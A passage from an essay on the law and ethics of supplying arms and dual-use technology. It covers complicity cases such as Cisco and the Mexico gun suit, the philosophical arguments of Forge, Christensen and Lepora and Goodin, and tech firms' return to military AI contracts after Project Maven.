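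The Supreme Court has since refused to extend the protection to services. In *Hencely v. Fluor*, decided in its 2025–26 term, an American soldier sued the military contractor Fluor over a suicide bombing at Bagram airfield in Afghanistan by a man who worked there under Fluor's contract. A lower court had blocked the claim, partly by relying on *Boyle*. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that *Boyle* involved a contract to buy equipment and a significant conflict between state law and a federal policy. A company that runs a base or a computer system for the army therefore cannot assume it has the same protection as one that builds a helicopter to the army's design.

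### Guns for Mexico's cartels

Mexico's lawsuit against seven American gunmakers was about civilian sales, but it tested how far a manufacturer is legally responsible for what criminals do with its products. Mexico alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers who supplied the drug cartels. A 2005 statute protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over the criminal misuse of their products. Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break the law themselves, arguing that the gunmakers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

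In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against Smith & Wesson. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" whose lawbreaking it fails to prevent (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). Aiding and abetting normally requires taking part in a crime and wanting it to succeed, and failing to prevent it is not enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law and was complaining about practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (Howe, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, 2025).

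The ruling leaves room for a better-supported case. A gunmaker that sold one corrupt dealer far more guns than honest customers could want might still lose, as the morphine seller in *Direct Sales* did in 1943. Under this reading, a military supplier would probably not be liable just for knowing in general that some customers commit abuses, but it might be if it had a long correspondence with a particular unit about its operations.

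### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, made unusually specific allegations against the network-equipment company Cisco. According to Justice Sonia Sotomayor's summary of their complaint, Chinese officials wanted a national system for tracking Falun Gong members online but lacked the engineers to build it. Cisco allegedly campaigned for the work, advertised its products in China as useful for the crackdown, and designed a system that could identify individual believers from their internet activity. The plaintiffs also allege that Cisco engineers in California kept improving the system, and that police used it to find people whom they then tortured. If this is true, Cisco tailored its product to the crackdown rather than just selling generic network equipment.

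No court has decided whether the allegation is true. The plaintiffs sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims for violations of international law in American courts. A district judge dismissed the case in 2014, an appeals court revived it in 2023, and the U.S. Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026. *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) holds, by six votes to three, that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international norms under the statute. Without a right to sue over the violations themselves, the plaintiffs could not sue Cisco for aiding and abetting them. The court also dismissed a claim against two Cisco executives under a 1991 law on torture, because it applies to a person who "subjects" someone to torture and does not mention those who help. Two of the three dissenters agreed with dismissing that claim.

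Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that creating a right to sue is up to Congress, and that such cases can damage foreign relations because judges would have to decide whether a foreign government had committed atrocities. Sotomayor dissented, writing that everyone agreed the alleged conduct would violate universally recognised norms, and that the majority was closing the courts to nearly all future victims. The majority did not hold that a company may lawfully build such a system, but its ruling gives companies much less reason to settle. Few plaintiffs had ever won a final judgment under the statute, while many more had obtained settlements, some worth millions of dollars.

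### When a supplier suspects but does not know

The Hague judges who sentenced van Anraat wanted to warn traders in weapons or their raw materials that without "increased vigilance" they could become involved in the most serious crimes. Bodies of law differ considerably in how much vigilance they require of suppliers.

In Dutch criminal law, a supplier who sees a significant probability of war crimes and ships anyway may be guilty. The statute of the International Criminal Court appears to require more, since the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, though lawyers dispute how strictly to read this. American criminal law often requires knowledge, but a supplier who refuses to find out may still be liable. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court explained that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate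 steps to avoid confirming it. A vague worry about a customer does not meet any of these tests.

Export law requires a supplier to act before the goods are exported. An EU exporter who is aware that an unlisted dual-use product is intended for chemical weapons, or for military use in an embargoed country, must tell the authorities and wait for them to decide whether a licence is needed. Member states may extend the licence requirement to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. A similar duty applies to unlisted surveillance technology if the exporter's due diligence shows that it is intended for repression. American rules count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and official guidance lists warning signs, such as a customer who turns down routine installation and training, or a freight company named as the final destination. An exporter who sees such signs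 is supposed to resolve the concerns before shipping, or else hold the goods or take the matter to the licensing office.

A supplier with suspicions should ask questions, keep a record of the answers, and report what it cannot explain. If the answers are credible and the buyer turns out to have lied, the supplier has a good defence. These duties are much weaker when the product is not on a control list and the country is not under an embargo. A company that sells ordinary lorries to an army accused of massacres may have nothing to report to the licensing office. Apart from the criminal law on complicity, its main guidance is the non-binding Guiding Principles.

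The law also covers less of what happens after delivery. While the original sale remains lawful, export officials will seldom require a manufacturer to withhold spare parts, or a cloud company to switch off a service, as Microsoft did to an Israeli unit in 2025. Each credible report of abuse makes it harder for a company that keeps supplying the buyer to claim that it only suspected misuse, and in the Netherlands its directors would have reason to worry about prosecution. After *Cisco*, the foreign victims probably could not sue the company in US federal court for helping to violate international law.

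## Philosophers on whether weapons may be designed and sold, from 2004

John Forge, the Sydney philosopher who defined "dual-use" by the risk of misuse, asked in *The Morality of weapons research* (2004) whether engineers should design weapons at all. At first he held that this was wrong unless an engineer had a strong assurance that the results would be used only as a just means in a just cause. He later decided that no engineer could have that assurance, and since 2013 he has argued that designing weapons is always wrong.

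### Forge's case against weapons research

Forge accepts that people and states may defend themselves, so his argument does not assume pacifism. He thinks the Soviet Union was right to build tanks to fight Germany in the Second World War, but he objects to the research that produces new weapon designs.

*Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021) discusses Forge's distinction between three kinds of purpose a weapon can have. The primary purpose of an assault rifle is to kill or injure people, because its designer made it to do that. Frightening an attacker into giving up is a derivative purpose, since the rifle frightens people only because it can kill them. Holding a flower in its barrel is a secondary purpose, which has nothing to do with the design. A designer therefore cannot say that she made only a deterrent, because a deterrent works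 by being a means to harm.

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge argues that anyone who knowingly supplies a means of harming people must be able to justify the harm. He calls this the means principle, and he thinks only preventing at least as much harm can provide that justification. The principle applies even to a weapons designer who says she harms nobody because her calculations in the laboratory don't hurt any person or animal.

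Designers often claim that justification by saying that their weapons are for defence. Forge replies that no weapon is inherently defensive. President Reagan presented his missile shield as protection against a Soviet attack, but Soviet leaders feared that the United States would strike first and use the shield to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived. Accurate bombs can help a pilot destroy a bridge without hitting a nearby hospital, but they can also help a pilot who wants to hit the hospital. Weapons built for deterrence are sometimes put to other uses. After the Cold War the United States rearmed cruise missiles that had been meant to deter the Warsaw Pact and fired them in the Gulf wars.

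Forge's last premise is that a weapon's design can still be used after the war that justified it. The T-34 tanks that helped defeat Hitler were justified, but the Soviet army used tanks of the same design to crush the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898, and German killing squads used it to murder Jews in the Soviet Union more than forty years later. Mikhail Kalashnikov told *The Times* in 2006 that it distressed him to see his rifle used to kill peaceful people, but that he calmed himself by remembering he had invented it "to protect the interests of my country". The rifles that North Vietnamese soldiers carried have probably rusted, but anyone with the right machinery can still make new ones from the same design.

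Forge concludes that a designer can never know that her work is justified, because she cannot foresee all these uses. In *The Real Costs of War* he adds that states go to war for their own interests, regardless of just war theory, so she cannot rely on her government's good intentions either.

This conclusion makes an unusual moral distinction between manufacturing weapons and designing them. Under it, an arms company may do nothing wrong by making an existing shell for a country under invasion, but its researchers do wrong by trying to improve that shell. Most critics since the 1930s had worried more about arms sales than about either activity.

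### Does defence need new designs?

In *Ours to question why*, Fabre (2025) found remarkable agreement in Parliament and the British press that defending the country against attack is a just cause for war. Forge can accept this, because a country that stopped designing weapons could still build the ones it knew how to make. But it would slowly fall behind any rival that kept designing. Britain was at peace when it began its radar experiments in 1935 and first flew the Spitfire in 1936. If its engineers had refused that work, Britain would have faced the German air force in 1940 with biplanes and no radar.

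In 2007 Forge still thought scientists could design weapons when their country was under immediate threat, but not in peacetime. The British example is a problem for that rule too, because a new aircraft takes years to develop and an invasion may take weeks. His later view avoids this difficulty by forbidding the work at all times, but it places a greater burden on the people who would bear the consequences.

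Galliott has worked on these questions for armed forces in several countries. Forge replied to him that if everyone agreed to a ban, nobody would have the weapons. This is true, but it does little to help an engineer deciding alone. People who find Forge persuasive can refuse such work much more safely in a democracy than in a dictatorship, so his argument would probably disarm the better governments first. Even a general agreement might not last, because some states could hide their weapons or rearm later.

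Forge's reply depends on his view that a designer can be to blame for the harm her weapon does but not for failing to prevent harm by refusing to design it. Galliott disagrees, arguing that people with the skill and resources to reduce harm ought to use them. An engineer might, for example, build a missile that recognises a Red Cross symbol and aborts the strike. Forge's point about the bridge and the hospital applies here, since a missile that can recognise a hospital can also be programmed to attack it. Still, an army that wants to obey the law would make fewer mistakes with such a missile, and Forge's rule would forbid engineers to design it.

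Galliott goes too far in the other direction when he suggests that a designer may sometimes be wrong to refuse work that everyone else has approved and needs her to do. By that standard, Joseph Rotblat might have been wrong to leave the Manhattan Project. A democracy can decide that it needs a weapon, but that doesn't entitle it to any particular physicist's labour.

Galliott also objected that Forge's reasoning would condemn car designers, whose products kill many people. David Resnik had made the same criticism in a review of Forge's earlier book. Forge answered that killing is not what a car is for, so the designer of a lorry is not responsible when a terrorist drives it into a crowd. This answer resolves the lorry case, but it also excuses nearly everyone who designs dual-use goods. An engineer who improves an encryption chip or a lorry engine has not made a weapon, even if she can see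 that the army will be her largest customer. Much of a modern army's strength comes from such products.

Forge's critics could also point out that his argument moves from one test to a much stricter one. He says that providing new means to harm is justified if there is good reason to believe it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. He then argues that a designer can never have good reason to believe her weapon will have *only* justified uses. If an anti-aircraft gun saves 100,000 people from bombing and a later government uses it to kill 1,000 rebels unjustly, the design passes the first test and fails the second. Forge could reply that nobody can add up the deaths in advance, but the same is true of refusing to design the weapon, and people have to make other serious decisions, such as whether to build a dam, on rough estimates of what may go wrong.

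Alex Leveringhaus, who reviewed both of Forge's books on weapons research, thought Forge had posed a formidable challenge and that it remained to be seen how to deal with it. The objections above weaken Forge's absolute conclusion more than his point about control. A company that stops selling a rifle still cannot stop other people from knowing how to make it.

### A right to security

In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015), James Christensen argues that everyone has a right to physical safety, including a right not to be assaulted, tortured or killed. States therefore have a duty to protect their citizens, and in any realistic world they need weapons to do it. Some states cannot make enough weapons, or good enough ones, so they must import them. A ban on the arms trade would, in his view, leave their citizens exposed because of where they happened to live. The drafters of the League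 of Nations Covenant had allowed for this problem in 1919.

Christensen thinks a rich country that could make its own weapons may also buy them abroad if that protects its people more efficiently. If a state may buy weapons, somebody must be allowed to sell them, so suppliers have a moral permission that does not depend on their motives. This permission is weaker for private firms than for the trade as a whole, because a single state-owned factory could in principle supply the buyer. Christensen thinks the benefits of competition create only a presumption in favour of letting private firms sell.

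One of Christensen's referees objected that arms firms profit from injustice, since states buy weapons because they fear aggressors. Christensen answered that locksmiths and insurers do too, and nobody wants to abolish them. The comparison works for a firm that arms a threatened country, but locksmiths don't normally supply burglars, so it works less well for a firm that also arms the country making the threat.

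The right to security also limits the trade. Some weapons, such as nerve gas and landmines, endanger too many people who are not legitimate targets. Nerve gas can drift far from the battlefield, and landmines can kill farmers long after a war. Christensen argues that if it is wrong to use a weapon, it is wrong to sell it. He makes a partial exception for nuclear weapons, because threatening to use them may make their use less likely. Even then, the seller would have to be reasonably sure that the buyer would never fire them.

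Landmines are a harder case than he suggests, because they are cheap and they slow an invading army. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because they feared a Russian attack. A government that maps its minefields and clears them after the war reduces the danger to civilians, but if it loses the war, it may be unable to clear them. If these governments are right that they need mines, the right to security supports arguments both for and against landmines.

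Christensen's other limit is on who may buy weapons. A state that arms a regime which kills and tortures its own people, or attacks other countries, becomes complicit in the regime's crimes. He thinks governments should refuse to sell to such regimes and stop their companies from doing so.

### Arming an oppressive regime for one's own safety

After 11 September 2001, the United States sold more weapons to governments that might help it fight terrorism. In 2006 the State Department reported serious abuses by the authorities in more than half of 25 countries important to the campaign. One recipient was Uzbekistan, where the department said torture was systematic and the police used suffocation and electric shocks. American officials could argue that their first duty was to protect Americans.

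Christensen makes four objections. The sales may not make anyone safer, because arming a regime that terrorists hate may help the terrorists recruit. Even if the sales did help, people have a right only to reasonable security. A rich mother in a safe neighbourhood does not owe her child a guard, although a guard would make the child slightly safer. Likewise, a government need not take every measure that would slightly reduce the risk of terrorism.

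He next objects that the government might have other ways to provide the same protection, such as better policing at home. His final and most serious objection is that a duty to protect people is only a duty to do so by permissible means. A man stuck in traffic on the way to a friend's wedding may not race through red lights to arrive on time. He may drive somewhat faster if a passenger is dying, but he must still take care not to kill anyone. A mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying child, even though one life would be lost either way.

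The heart example proves that there is a limit, but it does not show whether arms sales exceed it. The mother kills the stranger herself, whereas a government that sells rifles to Uzbekistan contributes to what the Uzbek police do. According to Christensen, the weapons are tools for abuse, they strengthen the regime against dissidents and against foreigners who might intervene, and the regime learns from the sale that it can torture people and still do business. These are good reasons not to sell rifles or electric batons, but weaker reasons not to sell a coastal radar, which is of little use for police abuse.

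Forge relies on the claim that harming someone is more serious than failing to protect them. Christensen deliberately avoids relying on it, which makes his objections more persuasive. Many people doubt the claim, and officials who take on the job of protecting the public and then neglect it may be doing harm, like a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer.

### When a bad government is under attack

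In *Arming the Outlaws*, Christensen (2019) asks whether it can be right to arm what he calls outlaw states, which oppress their own people or threaten others. He accepts that such a state may have legitimate security interests. Its rulers may fight mainly to stay in power, but they may also protect their people by keeping out a worse regime.

His best example is the weapons America sent to the Soviet Union under Lend-Lease. Stalin's rule was murderous, but Hitler's plans for the Soviet population were worse, so the weapons could be expected to reduce oppression overall. This differs from the Uzbek case, in which Americans were supposed to gain safety while Uzbeks suffered the harm.

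In The Conversation's *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified*, Christensen says that a seller must compare the sale with everything else it could do. Sending food, medicine or its own troops might help without giving the regime new tools of repression. The seller must also consider leakage, where the regime passes weapons on or looters take them from its stores. Lend-Lease arguably passes the comparison with alternatives, since the United States could not have landed an army in Russia in 1941. But the Soviet victory also harmed people in Warsaw and Budapest by leaving Stalin in control of eastern Europe for the rest of his life.

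Legitimate but unstable governments can present a similar problem. They may need weapons more urgently than anyone, but whoever overthrows them will take those weapons. The Taliban captured a great deal of American-supplied equipment when the Afghan government fell in 2021.

Christensen thinks arming rebels is even riskier, because a group that behaves well today may start killing civilians next year. A foreign government can withdraw aircraft it has sent to help rebels, but not rifles it has given them. He imagines that suppliers may one day be able to destroy their weapons by remote control. Suppliers of cloud services already have something close to that power. In 2025, Microsoft used it to cut off an Israeli unit.

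### How complicit is a supplier?

Christensen holds that arming a torturer makes the seller complicit, but sellers can be complicit to very different degrees. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to grade them. Hugo Slim's review recounts the question that prompted the book. A young soldier in a war-torn country asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when he raped people. She said yes, and then wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

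Lepora and Goodin hold that a person can be complicit in a wrong and still be doing the best thing available. Oskar Schindler, for example, contributed to the German war effort while saving Jews from the Holocaust. They would rather people admit and justify such complicity than deny it because they meant well. A supplier that arms a bad government against a worse one could make the same admission.

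They grade blame by four factors:

- **Badness (*B*)** is how bad the main wrong is.
- **Responsibility (*R*)** depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that the act would contribute, and knew that the thing it contributed to was wrong. It also counts if the helper could and should have known.
- **Contribution (*C*)** depends on how essential the help was, how close it came to the wrong, and whether the helper could reverse it, among other things.
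- **Shared purpose (*S*)** is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, the factors combine like this:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

There is no blame if *R* is zero, which is why a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless. There can still be plenty of blame when *S* is zero, so an arms maker cannot escape blame by saying that it wanted only to be paid.

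The blame also depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how guilty the wrongdoer is. *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, by georgia15, reproduces an example from the book in which one man kills a woman because another man has threatened to kill his wife. The man who made the threat is more to blame than the killer, although the killer did the worse thing.

The formula's second term oddly leaves out *B*, so sharing a petty thief's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's, unless whoever does the scoring allows for the difference in *S*.

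### One strike, three suppliers

Suppose an air force drops cluster bombs on a crowded market, knowing that only civilians are there. Each bomb scatters bomblets over a wide area, and some don't explode until a child picks them up. A company's targeting software selected the market from thousands of sites, and the air force ran the software on a general-purpose cloud service.

The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 1. *B* is 1 for all three firms because they contributed to the same strike, and *S* is 0 because none of them wanted it, so the blame is *R* × *C*. The bomb maker knew what its product did to towns, but the air force had other bombs it could have used. The software firm had adapted its program for the air force but believed that officers checked every target. The cloud provider rented the air force the same storage it rents to shops and hospitals, and had heard nothing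 worrying. The last two columns show what changes if all three had received credible reports of an earlier strike on a market and kept supplying the air force.

| Supplier | *C* | *R*, no reports | Blame | *R*, after reports | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-bomb maker | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Targeting-software firm | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Cloud provider | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

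The reports raise the software firm's score above the bomb maker's. They also more than quadruple the cloud provider's score, although its service has not changed. The bomb maker's score stays the same because the company knew enough from the start. On these scores, the software firm and the cloud provider are both more to blame if they learn what their customer does and keep supplying it. That could tempt them not to find out, but Lepora and Goodin's "should have known" standard is meant to prevent this.

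The numbers are easy to dispute. Someone who thought the software could not have run anywhere else in time might give the cloud provider a contribution of 0.5, which would raise its blame after the reports from 0.18 to 0.45. Estimating *C* requires the same kind of evidence about alternatives as the inconsequence argument. Slim found the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people to think through their position. That seems right, because people who use it to argue about a supplier have to say whether they disagree about what the supplier knew or about how much it helped.

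The software firm might not belong in the table. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) distinguish helpers from people who carry out a wrong together, each of whom is fully responsible for it. In the online summary, a researcher who improves facial recognition is a contributor to later abuses, but consultants are full partners in the wrong if they customise and install a database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. The software firm's engineers would be partners too if they had sat with the officers and helped them put markets on the list.

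### A missile for a democracy that may change

These writers would agree about many of the worst cases. On Christensen's account, a firm that sells nerve gas to a regime known for massacres does wrong because of both the weapon and the buyer. If the regime uses the gas on civilians, the firm also scores very high on Lepora and Goodin's scale. Forge would also condemn the chemists who developed the gas. They disagree more when the weapon is discriminating, the buyer is decent and nobody is at war.

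If an employer in a peaceful democracy asked an engineer to design a better anti-aircraft missile, Forge would tell her to refuse, because the design may still be in use long after her government has changed. Under Christensen's argument, she could normally accept, since her fellow citizens have a right to protection and the missile is not indiscriminate. If the country later became a dictatorship, he would want her company to stop supplying it.

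Lepora and Goodin's scale of complicity is of limited help to a missile designer, because when she finishes the design there is not yet a wrong for her to be complicit in. If a military government uses the missile twenty years later to shoot down an airliner full of refugees, her share of the blame will depend partly on whether she could and should have foreseen it. She probably could not have foreseen it if the country had free elections and independent courts when she designed the missile, but she should have thought harder about the risk if the president was already jailing judges.

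Regan and Davidovic take a position on AI-enabled weapons between Forge's refusal and a general permission. Their work is part of a recent debate about "just preparation for war", or when a state may build up the means to fight. They would allow such weapons on conditions, including that the state develops them in ways that make a security dilemma less likely. Otherwise rivals may feel threatened and rush their own weapons into service without enough testing.

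Christensen's answer is the most reasonable of these for the engineer, provided that her company would actually stop. A complete refusal protects people from a dictatorship that may never come, but it leaves others less protected from an enemy that may bomb them in the meantime. Forge is right, though, that stopping later will not recover the design. In 2007 he proposed that scientists who worked on weapons in an emergency should keep the patents, license them to the state only until the danger passed, and have the remaining weapons destroyed. He admitted that this might be utopian. It would not have worked for Kalashnikov's rifle, which factories in at least ten countries have made and others have copied. A company that runs software on its own servers could enforce such a licence much more easily, although an army might not want to depend on a weapon that its supplier could switch off during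 a war.

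## Technology companies leave and return to military work, 2017 to 2025

In 2018, Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a US military project that applied artificial intelligence to drone video, because its employees objected to the work. It also promised not to build AI for weapons. By July 2025, Google had dropped that promise and won a new Pentagon contract. Three other leading AI companies had also won contracts.

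### Project Maven

American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, set up a team to deal with this. Its first task was to supply software that could detect objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst. Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), named the campaign against Islamic State as the software's first use.

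People first labelled objects in stored footage, such as a truck in one frame and a building in another. Engineers then used the labelled frames to train a neural network, a program that adjusts its calculations until its answers match the labels. The trained network could mark similar objects in new footage. The team started with 38 classes of object, and its chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, hoped one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

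Marking a truck in an image does not itself harm anyone, but an analyst may pass the truck's position to someone who decides whether to bomb it. The same software might save lives by detecting a bus that a tired analyst had missed. The methods were dual-use, since they can also sort holiday photographs, but Google was adapting them for a military customer and knew what the customer wanted.

Google signed its Pentagon AI contract in September 2017, and the news site Gizmodo revealed it the following March. In April some 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asking for a policy against ever building "warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed the letter in full. The number of signatories later passed 4,000, according to Anderson's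 *Valley Pique*.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use the technology to help with both. They added, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." William Armstrong, the Victorian arms maker, had held the opposite view, that users were responsible for using an engineer's work legitimately.

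Their answer to the inconsequence argument was weaker. They said that Microsoft and Amazon's involvement made the project no less risky for Google, because Google had a special history, the motto "don't be evil" and the trust of billions of users. This is mostly a point about reputation, and it would give an engineer at the missile maker Raytheon no reason to object. But it raised the question of whom Google should answer to, since most of those users lived outside the United States and some lived where American drones flew.

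The employees' demand that Google never build warfare technology was broad enough to rule out helping a country resist an invasion. In their letter, they did not specify whether they objected to all armies, to American drone strikes or only to Google's involvement in them.

Some employees resigned in May, according to Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018). On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Fox Business' *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash* reported that she gave the backlash as the reason. Unlike the students who had failed to persuade Dow to stop making napalm, Google's protesters worked for the company, and its competitors would gladly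 have hired them.

### What Google promised

A week later Google published AI principles in which it said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose or use was to cause or "directly facilitate" injury to people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies that broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

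It is unclear whether Maven would have broken this pledge. The software's immediate purpose was to find objects in video, and any injury came later, after other people had made decisions. Whether that counts as "directly" facilitating injury depends on how closely the analysts worked with those who ordered strikes. The employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology but got a ban on weapons, a much smaller category. The Intercept (2018) had already reported that Google was not committing to refuse other military AI contracts.

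Peter Asaro, an academic who had helped write an outside letter against Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong". But he thought the surveillance promise was too open to interpretation, because norms differ around the world and it was unclear whose would apply, according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist quoted in Santa Clara University's *Google CEO* (2018), asked what responsibility developers keep for a dual-use product after its release.

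Google's principles dealt mostly with decisions before a product's release. The company would consider the product's main purpose, how easily someone could adapt it to do harm, whether other suppliers offered something similar, how large its effects would be, and whether Google had built it specially for the customer. These are sensible questions, close to those philosophers ask about complicity. Google said only that after a sale it would monitor its systems "in appropriate cases" and work to limit harmful uses.

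### Who took over

Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for American intelligence agencies, joined Maven soon after Google left, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion. The resulting system gives commanders a digital map for running operations. By March 2026 every American regional command was using it, and the Pentagon planned to make it a permanent programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

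In February 2024 an American official said that Maven's algorithms had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people had checked each suggestion. The employees had been right about where the technology was heading, but their protest seems to have achieved little beyond some delay if it is judged only by its effect on Maven.

The revolt had more effect on Google. Nolan (2026) writes that it made the company wary of any project for the American defence industry. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. One reason it gave was that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

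Microsoft stayed in the bidding. When some employees objected in 2019 to supplying headsets for soldiers, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Google soon set aside its caution, and in December 2022 it was one of four companies that won shares of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion.

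### Ukraine and the investors

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine became the arms industry's clearest example of a just customer since the Second World War. It was defending itself against conquest and was running out of shells. Anyone who thought Ukraine had a right to defend itself had to accept that somebody should make shells for it.

Many European investment funds had excluded arms companies on ethical grounds, as they excluded tobacco. The Swedish bank SEB tightened its exclusion in 2021, but from April 2022 it let some of its funds buy defence shares again, saying that many customers had changed their views. Some analysts argued that defence should count as a socially responsible investment because a society needs it to protect everything else it values.

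Until May 2024, the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, financed dual-use projects only if they expected to earn more than half of their revenue from civilian customers. It then dropped that condition, so a drone maker could borrow even if nearly all its buyers were armies. In March 2025 the bank also allowed loans for purely military projects such as barracks, but still not for weapons or ammunition. This limit is odd for a bank that wants to help Ukraine's neighbours defend themselves, because their armies cannot fight without ammunition.

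The investors had a good reason to reconsider, but the new classification was as crude as the old one. A fund buys shares in a whole company, and a company that makes shells for Ukraine may also sell bombs to a government that drops them on marketplaces. Ukraine's need has no bearing on whether those other sales are acceptable. Investors also stood to gain from changing their minds. Shares in Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, rose more than tenfold between the invasion and mid-2025. Buying shares from another investor gives the company no money, although strong demand for its shares makes it easier to raise more money.

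### Starlink

Ukraine also depended on a supplier that could switch its product off. Days after the invasion, Elon Musk's company SpaceX activated Starlink, its satellite internet service, over Ukraine, and soldiers were soon using it to communicate and direct artillery. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones.

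The best-known dispute concerned a Ukrainian attack in 2022 on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage near the coast, and that Ukraine's explosive drone boats lost their connection and washed ashore. Isaacson then corrected himself, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". He also said that American sanctions barred him from providing service in Crimea without the government's approval.

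"Complicit" was the wrong word, because complicity means contributing to a wrong. The fleet was firing missiles at Ukrainian cities, and an invaded country may attack the ships that bombard it. Musk's worry about escalation deserved more respect, since he feared a nuclear response. Ukraine later sank or damaged many of those ships without provoking one, though that does not prove the risk was negligible when he decided.

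A more basic objection is that Musk could make the decision at all. He had no intelligence service, answered to no voters and had no duty to explain himself to Ukraine. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, disrupting troops near Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report was accurate, soldiers lost their communications during a battle because of a private individual's decision.

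Some of this was the customers' fault. Ukraine had come to rely on a civilian service, much of it donated, without agreeing with SpaceX on how its army could use it. The Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under a contract in 2023. If both sides accept a use restriction before the fighting starts, the army has time to find another supplier, which it can't do in the middle of an operation.

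### The AI companies change their rules

Until January 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". It then removed those words but kept a ban on using the models to develop weapons or harm people. The company said it wanted to permit national-security work such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In November Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence agencies, and in December OpenAI agreed to work with the arms company Anduril on systems that defend against drones.

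Google removed its list of forbidden AI applications on 4 February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI together, including for national security. Google now promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

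Google's explanation might justify some work on weapons, but the company also deleted its pledge against surveillance that violates international norms. A democracy does not need such surveillance to compete with China, and if Google is doing the work because of democratic values, those values were a reason to keep the pledge.

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI. Hundreds of Google employees protested again in 2026, over a classified contract, but this time the company went ahead with it.

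### "An affirmative obligation"

Two weeks after Google changed its principles, Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, published a defence of such work. Most earlier defenders had argued that a company may supply the military. Karp and Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic*, argue that software engineers must. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

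1. The American state made Silicon Valley's success possible and still protects it.
2. Its engineers therefore have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the nation.
3. Adversaries will build AI weapons whatever Americans decide.
4. The United States and its allies need such weapons to deter them, and should settle through democratic debate when to use force.
5. So engineers should build the weapons and leave the choice of wars to that debate.

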